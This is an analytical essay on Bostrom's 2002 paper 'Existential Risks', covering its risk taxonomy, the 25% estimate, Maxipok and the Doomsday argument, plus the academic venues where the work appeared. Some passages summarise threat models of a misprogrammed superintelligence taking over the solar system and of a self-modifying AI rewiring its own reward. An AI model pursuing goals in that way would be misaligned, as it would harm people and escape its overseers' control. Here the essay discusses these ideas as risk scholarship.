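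Bostrom gave badly programmed superintelligence one short paragraph. He wrote that the people who create the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He called this the mistake of raising a subgoal to a supergoal. People want a mathematical problem solved as a means to something else, and they would give up long before the work killed them. If the solution is the machine's final goal, nothing in its programming would make it stop there, and more matter would always give it more computing power, so it could kill people without hating them. In a note, Bostrom called the mass-media picture of a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability extremely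 improbable.

In 1997 Bostrom had asked whether programmers could guarantee a superintelligence's obedience and had left the question open. In the 2002 paper he described a specific way they could fail. He still assumed, without arguing for it in this passage, that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it enough power to take control of the solar system.

The risk of an engineered pathogen had the most concrete evidence. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones, and had published the work openly. By contrast, Bostrom called the risk from asteroids and comets "very small", and he left supervolcanoes and supernovae off the list as too unlikely to destroy humanity. Humans had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but had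 no such record with their own inventions.

### Crunches and the "dysgenic" passage

In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. A collapsed civilization might be unable to rebuild because it had already used up the most accessible coal, oil and ore. A religious or ecological movement might take over the world, halt technological progress and use surveillance or mind control to make itself impossible to overthrow. Or reaching a posthuman world might be too difficult. Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and should not dominate planning.

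"Dysgenic" pressure is the crunch that has aged worst. Bostrom wrote that an advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places people with greater intellectual achievement seemed to be having fewer children. Over a long period, this selection might make the species less intelligent and more fertile. He gave three reasons for discounting the idea. Measured IQ had risen dramatically over the past century, although researchers disagreed about whether this reflected real gains in ability. Parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence and health. And natural selection in humans is so slow that other developments would make the question irrelevant long before selection had any significant effect.

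One objection to including this scenario is that "dysgenic" is a word from the eugenics movement, which tried to control who had children, and that listing the idea among threats to humanity makes it look respectable. In Bostrom's defence, he put the word in quotation marks, proposed no restrictions on anyone, and argued mostly against the scenario. But he had left supervolcanoes out of the bangs because they seemed too unlikely, and his third reason is strong enough that he should have left this scenario out by the same standard. The 2013 paper mentions it only in a note, which gives an irreversibly degenerating gene pool as one of several conceivable reasons why a collapsed civilization might not recover.

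### Shrieks

A shriek is a future in which some form of posthumanity arrives but is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom's main example begins with an upload of one person's mind. Its owner could run it faster, add hardware and streamline its design. Past some point, the upload might be clever enough to improve itself, and each improved version would be better at making the next. If this happened suddenly, one mind would become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly as they were. It could invent new technologies and perfect the designs for nanotechnology, and it might be able to stop others from uploading. If it did, the posthuman world would reflect the preferences of one egoist.

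The scenario is much less convincing if the gains do not come "suddenly". If they shrink or arrive over decades, other people have time to upload themselves or organize against the leader. Bostrom had relied on the same feedback loop in 1997 without saying why its gains should not shrink.

The next shriek is flawed superintelligence, which Bostrom described in a single sentence. A badly programmed machine takes over and carries out the faulty goals it has been given. The last named shriek is a repressive world government, in which the superintelligence may work exactly as its makers intended. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could choose its goals, and the whole future might then follow the peculiar values of its owners or designers. Bostrom thought shrieks had "substantial probability". All three depend, or could depend, on one mind or group getting far ahead of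 everyone else.

A bad superintelligence is hard to place in this scheme. A bang ends Earth-originating intelligent life, but a machine that converts the solar system into a calculator is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) similarly say in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, that an AI takeover could kill every human without ending human-originating civilization. Bostrom recognized part of the problem in a note to the crunches, where he wrote that a superintelligence that held humanity back forever would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity, or else the result would be a shriek. (The note has "whimper" where the sense requires "crunch".) By that reasoning, the fourth-ranked bang might also be a shriek.

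### Whimpers

In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then slowly and irreversibly loses what we value. One version is conquest by aliens in the distant future, a problem Bostrom was content to leave to our descendants. The other is evolution, which he explained in an appendix.

Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than humans do. Some, whom Bostrom called hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on things that bring no economic return, such as play or conversation. Others would put everything into growth and would gradually outcompete them. With perfectly enforced property rights, the hobbyists would only become poorer relative to the others. If the two groups began with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' grew at 1.8% a year while the others' grew at 2%, the hobbyists would hold about 12% of the total after a thousand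 years, though they would be vastly richer than when they started. Without secure property rights, they could lose everything and die out, and whatever replaced them might not be conscious.

A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a rival society that did not do this would outgrow it. Bostrom concluded that the only escape might be a singleton, a world order with one independent agent at the top. This could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could allow plenty of diversity. But a stable world power is also among the crunches and shrieks he feared. He acknowledged this in a 2013 note, warning that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone would create serious existential risks of its own.

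### What counts as lost potential

The definition depends on the word "potential", which is vague. It doesn't specify how much potential must be destroyed, one of two nuances of the concept that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* discusses. It also isn't obvious what losing potential means. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. The two can differ. If a war cut the chance of a flourishing future from 80% to 8%, the best future we could reach would be as good as before, so in one sense our potential would be intact, but the future's expected value would have fallen by nine-tenths.

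A more serious objection is that the definition builds in a contested view of what the future is for. Under the 2002 definition, failing to become posthuman is an existential disaster. Bostrom himself concluded that without technology, our chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. Even a healthy, peaceful world that stayed at today's level of technology is listed as a crunch, though a reader might be content with it. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes a related complaint, mainly about a later definition by the philosopher Toby Ord. If fulfilling our potential means creating as much total wellbeing as possible, then it would be an existential catastrophe for everyone to adopt an ethics that does not add up wellbeing this way. The writer favours adding it up but still thinks the terminology is needlessly biased.

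Bostrom admitted that nobody can identify shrieks without deciding what is desirable. For example, he noted that if a desirable future has to include most of the people now alive, a smooth transition to a posthuman world in eighty years would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died first. He left that problem unsolved and relied on scenarios that would count as shrieks on most reasonable views.

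The 2013 paper changed the vocabulary. Bostrom replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, meaning control over nature and economic productivity close to the maximum that is feasible, and sorted the risks by whether and how humanity gets there:

| 2002 class | Nearest 2013 class | Meaning in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
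| Crunches | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Shrieks | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed |
| Whimpers | Flawed realization or subsequent ruination | A good start is doomed from within, or later events ruin it |

Bostrom later put the two whimpers in different classes. The evolutionary one became a kind of flawed realization, in which a good beginning contains the cause of its own decline. Flawed realization also includes a rich world run by machines, with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Hostile aliens became the main example of subsequent ruination.

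The grid also grew to five levels of scope, up to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations, and three levels of severity: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, notes an intermediate version from 2008, in which existential risks were already "transgenerational". Bostrom's new definition referred to "premature" extinction, so it no longer counted as an existential disaster if a civilization died out after achieving most of what it could.

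He also answered the charge of bias by arguing that the first two classes are purely descriptive and that the other two depend partly on values, as "democracy" does. We can agree that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy without settling the hard cases. Bostrom thought we should preserve our ability to find better ideas about value and act on them, since our present ones may be confused. This is a good reason to avoid any outcome that closes off future options, but it does not show that a society has suffered a catastrophe if it freely and continually chooses to stay below technological maturity. The 2013 scheme would still count such a society as permanently stagnant if it never changed its mind.

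### The 25% judgement

Bostrom described a direct and an indirect way to estimate our chances of avoiding existential disaster. The direct way is to assign a probability to each disaster scenario, add the probabilities and subtract the total from one. Addition works only if the scenarios exclude one another, for example if each probability is the chance that a particular disaster will be the one that ends our prospects. If two independent risks are 20% each, the chance of at least one disaster is 36%, but adding them gives 40%.

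The indirect way uses general facts about our situation. Bostrom considered the absence of visible aliens, which may mean that civilizations like ours rarely last. He also considered the simulation argument and the Doomsday argument, which is based on our place in the order of human births. People may also overrate scenarios that make good stories. A sudden, pointless extinction would make a bad film, so we may find it less believable than we should. This part of the paper was the closest to his academic work on probability.

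Bostrom then wrote that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion, and it is hard to see how he got the number. He ranked the bangs but gave none of them a probability. Of the indirect arguments, he wrote that the lack of any sign of aliens could not tell us very much, that applying the Doomsday argument to our actual case would be a mistake, and that the evidence on bias in judging risk was ambiguous. He did think the remaining one, the simulation argument, was pessimistic, but he did not turn it into a figure either.

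Bostrom did not say what period the 25% covered, although he called human activity the main source of risk over "a couple of centuries or less". The period makes a large difference. In 2013, he cited a British government review of the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% in a century. At that rate, reaching 25% would take almost 290 years. The 2013 paper called estimates of 10–20% for this century fairly typical, and mentioned an informal poll of experts whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. Because the 25% has no end date, we cannot tell whether these lower figures mean that he had become more optimistic.

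The 25% estimate is not absurd. If the ten named bangs were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of only 2.8% to produce that total. But someone who thought 0.5% each more reasonable would get a total of about 5%, and nothing in the paper would show that they were wrong. *Democratising Risk*, a post by Luke Kemp's co-author announcing their joint paper, argues more broadly that the study of existential risk lacks "a rigorous and safe methodology", and the charge of lacking rigour is fair at least for the 25% estimate.

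Bostrom later offered a partial defence of high estimates. Suppose a scientific analysis puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is badly flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities, but it doesn't justify raising an estimate from a few per cent to 25%. The 2002 paper has a better fallback argument: even a risk of about 1% would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake, and that is enough to support most of the paper's policy advice.

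### Which technologies to speed up

Bostrom called for more research on existential risk, complaining that scholars had written more about the dung fly. He also wanted an international system for sharing the cost of safety. His most original proposal was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences against nanotechnology come before the weapons and vaccines come before engineered viruses. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating robots could be fatal. But he argued that people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

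Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies that should be developed faster. He argued that it could advise on policy, and that it would speed up nanotechnology so much that less time would pass between the arrival of dangerous replicators and working defences. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless it was important to reach superintelligence through uploads, which nanotechnology would make easier. He thought we would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself at some point "no matter what".

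This argument holds only if waiting does not make superintelligence safer. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of disaster whenever it comes, waiting for it exposes us to a 10% risk from nanotechnology, and an early superintelligence would remove that 10%. Our chance of survival is then 80% if it comes early and 72% if it comes late. But if programmers use the extra time to learn how to set its goals, and cut the risk from 20% to 5%, waiting gives us an 85.5% chance of survival. Bostrom did not discuss this possibility, although his example of the giant calculator involves a programming mistake, which more research might prevent. His case is also weaker now because AI has advanced quickly while self-replicating nanotechnology remains theoretical, so there is less reason to rush superintelligence as a protection against nanotechnology. MacAskill and Assadi now list international agreements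 that would give humanity more time before general AI as one way to improve the future.

### Preemptive force

The most troubling advice is to use force, if necessary, against countries that refuse to cooperate. Bostrom imagined that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Everyone can foresee that destructive replicators will be much easier to build than defences. Designs are already on the internet, and other laboratories will soon catch up. Most nations agree to limit and monitor the use of assemblers, but a few refuse. Bostrom argued that the cooperating nations should first try persuasion and pressure. If these fail, they should use or threaten force, even against a country that has attacked nobody, because he considered going ahead without enough regulation an act of aggression against the rest of the world. The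 force should be no greater than necessary, and the coalition might owe compensation to the country's people, most of whom would bear little blame.

If we grant all the facts in the story, the conclusion is hard to reject, but a real government would never have them all. It would have intelligence reports, disputed forecasts and its own interests. By Bostrom's argument, it also could not wait for proof, because the proof might be the end of the world. A year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that inspectors never found. The argument also extends to cases Bostrom did not intend. A government that feared badly programmed superintelligence more than he did could use it to justify attacking a country whose AI laboratories were following his advice to hurry.

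Bostrom could reply that he was describing a last resort and wanted democracies to think about it calmly in advance. In 2013, he gave more weight to the opposite danger, warning that speculative talk of risk could excuse self-serving aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts at prevention might increase existential risk overall. He did not withdraw the earlier passage there, but he added a caution that the assembler story needed.

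### Maxipok

The advice in the 2002 paper ends with a rule of thumb that Bostrom called Maxipok. Under this rule, anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called it at best a prima facie suggestion, since there are other moral aims. He meant it to help people set priorities, because reducing an abstract risk gives donors less of a warm feeling than helping someone who is visibly suffering.

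Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is best. Whatever we do, there is a tiny chance that a bubble of collapsing vacuum from a distant galaxy is already on its way to destroy us. Because the worst case therefore always includes extinction, a follower of maximin should choose whatever is most enjoyable if we are all about to die, which Bostrom observed would mean that we should all start partying. Under maxipok, we should still reduce the risks we can affect, because doing so makes an acceptable future more probable.

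In 2013, Bostrom added a numerical estimate to the argument. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth 10^8 (a hundred million) lives, without counting space colonies or digital minds. The calculation assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and that bringing a new person into existence is as good as preserving a similar life. People who reject those assumptions may still want to prevent extinction, but the calculation does not commit them to putting it ahead of almost everything else.

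Even those who accept the arithmetic may doubt the rule. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that the size of the future makes it important to improve the future in any lasting way, and that reducing existential risk is only one way to do so. MacAskill and Assadi developed this into the most detailed recent case against Maxipok. In their main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilization 5% less valuable. If a future without that government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, then:

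- without the government, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99;
- with the government, it is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

Under maxipok, the government is the better choice because it raises the chance of an okay outcome from 99% to 100%. But the expected value falls by 0.04, because avoiding extinction adds 0.01 and the worse future subtracts 0.05.

The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and quote a 2013 reply to Beckstead in which Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. They reject three arguments for the assumption. The first is that any decent civilization will eventually find its way to the best state, but they reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. The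 second is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. They answer that even if goodness has a limit, badness does not seem to, so futures could still vary greatly in how bad they are. The third is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that everything else is almost worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this claim, but argue that different groups might divide up space and some might use their share well and others badly, so the total value could still fall anywhere between the two extremes.

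Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended the rule. One argued that a rule of thumb can only be better or worse than other rules, not true or false, and that the critics had not shown that people who followed their broader advice would do better. This fits Bostrom's statement that Maxipok is "at best" a rule of thumb, though he also made the stronger claim that reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration". The same reader suggested that most things we could permanently lock in would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we might have had, so they would count as existential catastrophes and following Maxipok would already mean avoiding them.

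That reply again runs into the problem that the definition sets no threshold for a drastic loss. Forming the world government in the example means losing 5% of the future forever. Maxipok forbids the government if that loss counts as drastic, because the government would then itself be an existential catastrophe, and requires it otherwise. Another reader defended the rule on practical grounds, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values to lock in.

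## The academic record: the Doomsday argument, the philosophy essays and the journals

The Doomsday argument plays only a small part in *Existential Risks*, but it was close to the centre of Bostrom's academic work when he wrote that paper. It is also the best evidence that his interest in extinction came from philosophy. The philosopher John Leslie and his critics had been debating the argument in the *Philosophical Quarterly* and *Mind* since 1992, five years before Bostrom put "Predictions from Philosophy?" on the web.

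### From numbered balls to birth rank

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie developed it. Bostrom explained it with two urns. One contains ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards, and you don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and get number 7. The chance of that was one in ten if the urn holds ten balls, and one in a million if it holds a million. If you began by thinking both equally likely, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives:

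P(ten balls, given number 7) = (0.5 × 1/10) / (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

Carter and Leslie applied the same reasoning to people, with your place in the order of human births as the number on the ball. Bostrom put that place at about 60 billion. If humanity will end after either 100 billion or 100 trillion births, a rank of 60 billion is a thousand times more likely in the first case. By this reasoning, someone who had studied the dangers and put the chance of the earlier end at 1% should raise it to about 91%.

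The calculation starts from that 1%, which has to come from evidence about wars, diseases and other hazards. A philosopher who takes the Doomsday argument seriously therefore has a professional reason to study how humanity might die out.

Many people object that any particular birth rank is improbable, so having a low one cannot tell us much. Bostrom replied that a low rank is still evidence, because it is more probable if the total number of humans who will ever live is small than if it is large. Your rank could have been two trillion, which would have ruled out a total of 100 billion, and you have learned that it isn't.

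Deciding whom to count is harder. Bostrom noted that the Doomsday argument gives a separate prediction for each class of beings we include. If we count future superhuman computers among our successors, it predicts an early end for humans and computers together. If we leave them out, it predicts an early end for humans only, which might happen because machines replace us.

Bostrom had once thought he could explain why the Doomsday argument was flawed, but by 1997 he was "not so certain anymore". Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe*, traced the argument to a premise he called the Self-Sampling Assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random member of some suitable group of observers. He defended the assumption and then explored its strange consequences. Suppose Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of people will descend from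 them. Under the assumption, they would be extremely unlikely to be the first two of billions, so they can apparently be almost sure that Eve won't conceive. If they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer walks past their cave, they seem able to make one appear.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to apply the Doomsday argument to our actual case. In *The doomsday argument*, Bostrom (2008) nevertheless wrote that philosophers had found "no simple or trivial flaw" in it. These statements are consistent if the flaw is subtle. In his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, he traced the argument's weakness to the lack of an agreed way to decide which group of observers to count ourselves among. The book is about a general method, and the Doomsday argument is one of its applications. Bostrom's online *Preprint archive* sorts work on the method under six headings,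 including cosmology, biology and quantum mechanics.

By 2002, the Doomsday argument itself gave Bostrom little reason to expect extinction. The debate around it may have influenced him more, because that debate had already led Leslie to write a book about how humanity could end.

### What Leslie had already covered

In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie surveyed the dangers and then used the Doomsday argument to raise his estimate of the risk. He discussed nuclear, biological and chemical war, pollution, the greenhouse effect, disease, asteroids and comets, volcanoes, supernovae, genetic engineering, self-replicating nanomachines, computers that might replace us, and physics experiments that might destroy everything around them. He also allowed for dangers nobody had thought of.

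Of Bostrom's eleven bangs, only the shutdown of a simulation has no clear counterpart in Leslie's survey. Even the hazards that Bostrom left out as too unlikely resemble Leslie's, including black hole explosions and mergers. Bostrom also used the book as a source for the world's supply of plutonium, the record of mass extinctions and the ethics of extinction. This is much better evidence of influence than a shared theme. Bostrom could therefore have taken most of his catalogue of disasters from a philosopher's book, published by an academic publisher, without help from a mailing list.

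Leslie took some of these dangers from outside philosophy, though. The nanomachines, for example, came from Drexler, whom Bostrom had also read. Because Leslie was writing about extinction, his survey doesn't cover most of Bostrom's crunches and shrieks.

Bostrom (2009) reported that Leslie put the chance of humanity dying out within five centuries at 30%, partly because of the Doomsday argument. If the risk were constant, that would be about 7% a century.

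### A philosophy that predicts

Bostrom gave "Predictions from Philosophy?" the subtitle "How philosophers could make themselves useful". He thought technology was raising large questions, some about the survival of intelligent life. In his view, scientists found these questions too complicated and left them to politicians and the popular press. He wanted a few very able people to become polymaths and work on them full-time. He accepted that nobody can master every science and that specialists would remain as necessary as ever.

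He thought philosophers were good candidates because many sciences had begun inside philosophy, philosophers learn to analyse arguments and clarify concepts, and some old philosophical problems, such as consciousness and personal identity, bear on the future. People who believe that computers cannot be conscious will be less willing to let machines gradually replace humans, while those who believe they would survive a scan that destroys the brain will be more willing to become uploads. Bostrom suggested that if these problems have correct solutions that hard thinking can reach, intelligent civilizations will tend to find the solutions and act on them.

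That is a lot to assume, since philosophers have argued about personal identity for centuries without agreeing. People's behaviour also depends on what they believe, true or not, so an opinion poll might predict it better than a sound philosophical theory.

### The Great Filter

Bostrom's most developed example combines philosophy with biology and engineering. By the estimate he used, the visible universe has about 10^20 habitable planets, yet we see no sign that a civilization from any of them has spread through space. In a 1996 essay, Robin Hanson called whatever prevents this expansion the Great Filter. At least one step between a habitable planet and a civilization that colonizes space must be extremely improbable. Either we have already passed that step through great luck, or it is still ahead of us and we will probably fail at it.

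In August 1996, NASA announced that researchers had found possible traces of life in a meteorite from Mars, although other scientists soon disputed the finding. Bostrom asked what would follow if life really had started independently on Mars. It would probably have started on a great many other planets too, so the origin of life could not be the filter. He put the probability above 99% that at least one of these assumptions would then be false:

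- Simple life has a significant chance of evolving into a civilization like ours.
- Such a civilization, if it prospers for a few hundred more years, will probably learn to build von Neumann probes, machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.
- A civilization with these probes can colonize space cheaply and has a significant chance of choosing to do so.
- We would notice if a wave of colonization reached the Earth.

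Bostrom then looked for the weakest assumption. Our ancestors went from apes to civilization in about two million years, which is very fast for evolution, so that step was probably not the filter. Earlier steps, such as the appearance of complex cells or sexual reproduction, might have been. He thought it would be extraordinary if none of several billion civilizations ever launched a probe. They might all refrain if each had superintelligent advisers who discovered the same good reason not to colonize space, and he considered this less implausible than it sounds.

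A more alarming possibility was that civilizations destroy themselves before they can build the probes. Nanotechnology would make the probes possible, perhaps within a few decades, but it might also be so dangerous that practically every civilization that invents it dies out. Evidence about the filter was therefore also evidence about our chances of surviving the next hundred years.

Carter and Leslie had reasoned from our place in the order of human births, and Hanson from the lack of any sign of alien civilizations. Bostrom pointed out that these different lines of reasoning can lead to the same conclusion, that we are likely to perish soon. Leslie had published his work in philosophy journals and with an academic press, while Hanson's essay was a work in progress on his own web page. Bostrom drew on both and called Hanson's overview "excellent". A remark about the timing of NASA's announcement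 suggests that this passage was in the first version, from April 1997. If so, Bostrom was already combining academic philosophy with the work of an Extropians list regular, which fits a mixed origin better than a purely academic one.

### Superintelligence, simulations and transhumanism in the essay

Bostrom also proposed a new discipline, the "philosophy of superintelligence". He put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50%. He asked whether programmers could make such a machine good, whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions, and whether one superintelligence could control another. These questions about control go further than anything in "How Long Before Superintelligence?".

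His example was a machine he called autopotent, meaning that it understands itself and can change itself however it likes. If it were rewarded with pleasure for solving a physics problem, it would realize that it could rewire itself to feel the pleasure directly, and would lose interest in physics. Bostrom's solution was to make solving the problem its ultimate goal. It would then have no motive to deceive itself, because feeling successful would not solve the problem.

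By 2002 Bostrom had seen the danger in this solution. The superintelligence that builds the giant calculator in *Existential Risks* has the same kind of goal. His 1997 discussion, which he had called "naive, oversimplified and very preliminary", missed this danger.

The essay also contains a forerunner of the simulation scenario. Bostrom retold a story from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which creatures inside a computer program discover evidence of the computer they are running on and contact its owner. At the time, Bostrom knew of no good reason why anyone would simulate our universe, and he called the subject "very wild speculation". In 2002 he ranked the shutdown of our simulation third among the bangs. He developed the story into an argument through his own work on probability.

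The essay now ends with a long section on transhumanism and an invitation to the World Transhumanist Association. At least part of that section dates from after April 1997, because Bostrom mentions a transhumanist conference in San Jose that summer. The essay may therefore look more closely tied to the movement now than it did to its first readers.

### The debate in *Futures*

"When Machines Outsmart Humans" presented Bostrom's forecast in an academic journal about the future. Bostrom calculated that the fastest computer would reach his upper estimate of the brain's power before 2019, as the supercomputer Summit did. He repeated his 1997 points that AI could be copied cheaply and would progress rapidly beyond the human level, and argued that it would speed up research in every field. He also thought it would be a mistake to see such a machine as a mere tool, since it could make its own plans.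 He was more cautious than in 1997 about runaway improvement, writing that AI research might reach diminishing returns and that there seemed to be no clear way to predict whether it would.

*Futures* published the article in 2003 and organized a symposium of five commentators around it. Bostrom answered each of them in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. He mentioned there that he had written the article in 1999, so their criticism came too late to shape it.

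Ellen Jenkins objected that Bostrom had confused progress on AI's modest, immediate goals with progress towards autonomous and highly intelligent machines. She was most astonished by his claim that it was trivial to connect a computer to the world. She argued that cameras and robot arms do not give a machine the culture, social life and emotion that shape human experience. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can still develop normal minds, so a machine would not need especially rich senses. This is a good answer about how much information a mind needs, but a weaker one about culture, because those people still grow up among other people. Bostrom conceded that "outsmart" was an unfortunate word, since it suggested that the machines would plot against us.

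Steve Fuller accepted that such machines might arrive but doubted they would matter so much. He argued that history depends on knowledge available to a critical mass of reasonably well-off people, and that Bostrom had given no reason to think ordinary people would have superhuman computers. Bostrom replied that AIs would be cheap to copy, and that even a few could change the world by inventing things such as nanotechnological assemblers. He admitted that he did not know how soon most people would have access.

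Jerry Ravetz thought that anyone familiar with the failures of computer systems would stop imagining that machines simply keep getting smarter. He argued that software's faults grow as the software does. Bostrom answered that this was at best a problem for hand-written programs. He argued that brains work reliably even though their neurons do not, and that a machine built on the same principles could tolerate errors too.

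Rakesh Kapoor considered the whole project undesirable. He called AI "value-less and soul-less" and asked whether it would help the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom thought this set too high a standard, because a technology can be very valuable without ending poverty, war and climate change. He agreed that machine intelligence carried considerable risks, but said that it might reduce others and that slowing its development might not make it safer. Kapoor also mentioned Bostrom's part in the transhumanist movement, which Bostrom defended as an ethical effort to steer technology towards broad human benefit.

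The fifth commentator, Graham Molitor, seemed to accept all the main claims. The symposium is the best evidence that academics took the forecast seriously enough to criticize it in print. Judging by Bostrom's replies, the commentators argued about whether he was right and did not ask where he got his ideas.

### Where the papers appeared

Bostrom published articles on the Doomsday argument and related puzzles in three well-established philosophy journals, *Mind* in 1999, *Erkenntnis* in 2000 and *Synthese* in 2001. In *Mind*, he defended the argument against an attempted refutation by Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver. Because these journals had no connection with transhumanism, their acceptance of his work is good evidence that specialists respected his reasoning about probability, but those specialists were not judging his views on nanotechnology or superintelligence. The articles came out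 after his 1997 web papers and cannot have been their source, although he had a preliminary paper on the Doomsday argument online by the time he last revised "Predictions from Philosophy?" in 1998.

The journal that printed "How Long Before Superintelligence?" is obscure. Bostrom calls it the *International Journal of Futures Studies* on the paper itself, but *Future Studies* in the references to "Predictions from Philosophy?". García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* lists only Bostrom's article from it, though a bibliography of literary theory is unlikely to give a full list. It is unclear who edited the journal or whether anyone reviewed its papers. Publication there adds little to the paper's academic standing. *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted the paper in 2006.

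The journal that published *Existential Risks* began in early 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association's *Journal of Transhumanism*, founded by Bostrom and Pearce, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*. Bostrom was the first editor-in-chief, and Hanson had taken over by October 1998.

Hanson (1998), in *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, asked the Extropians list for volunteers to review papers. He wanted a paragraph from each about their expertise, with evidence such as degrees, publications or projects. Bostrom's journal had published two articles by then, and its slowest review had taken three weeks. Hanson, its editor, was working at Berkeley, in the Bay Area, at the time.

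Mark Walker, a research associate at the University of Toronto, became editor in early 2001. In *Ruminations on the Journal of Transhumanism*, Walker (2001) wrote that he wanted to judge each paper by the normal standards of its field, so that a paper on law would have to be good enough for a law journal. He hoped to reach university academics, but admitted that transhumanism was "not exactly academic mainstream".

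On 19 July, Walker (2001) announced the journal's new name in *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Four days later, he told the list that the name had been changed for public relations. He had given papers at a Canadian philosophy congress without using the word "transhumanism", and when he mentioned it afterwards it was "a real conversation stopper". The board chose one of Bostrom's suggestions for the new name. The journal's official history dates the change to November 2004, when another organization took over, but Walker's messages are better evidence because they were written at the time. By March 2002, when *Existential Risks* came out, a reader could easily have thought the journal had no link to the transhumanist movement.

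Each of the journal's early volumes was a single article, according to the list in *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2003). Past, present or future editors wrote five of the first ten, with two by Hanson and one each by Bostrom, Walker and James Hughes. Walker's article came out in the same month as Bostrom's. Walker (2002), in *New Volume of the Journal of Evolution and Technology*, advertised it to the mailing list and invited comments in an "open peer section". Blackford, a later editor, credited all four men with distinguished contributions to the transhumanist movement.

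The Oxford repository lists Bostrom's *Existential Risks* as "Peer reviewed", and there is no particular reason to doubt this. The journal has historically accepted only about 20% of submissions, by its own account, and both Hanson and Walker wanted it to meet academic standards. But the review may not have been independent. Bostrom had founded the journal, edited it and helped to rename it, and Hanson had looked for reviewers on the list where Bostrom posted. Nobody has named the reviewers. They may have been the best-informed readers available, since few other people knew much about both nanotechnology and superintelligence, but they may also have shared assumptions that an outsider would have challenged.

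Bostrom's choice of journal is weak evidence about where his ideas came from. He could have developed them entirely within philosophy and still sent the paper there, because many mainstream journals avoided subjects that seemed so speculative.

### Early academic readers

Early academic citations of *Existential Risks* from outside this circle are hard to find. In his 2009 survey, Bostrom counted three serious books and one major paper, his own, on existential risk in recent years. The books were by Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees (2003) and the American judge Richard Posner (2004). Rees was the most pessimistic, giving humanity no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom was not a neutral judge of his own paper's importance, but his count shows how few scholars were writing about the subject. With so few potential readers, a lack of early citations does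 not mean that academics had read the paper and rejected it.

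## What the drafts, acknowledgements and references show

The earliest dated text of "How Long Before Superintelligence?" has no acknowledgements, and its reference list is unfinished. Bostrom (1997) labelled it version 1.1, so he had presumably written at least one earlier version. In the text now on his website, he thanks five people for their suggestions and cites more neuroscience. Comparing the two texts shows what changed while other people were reading the paper, but he may have made many of the changes unprompted.

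### From draft to article

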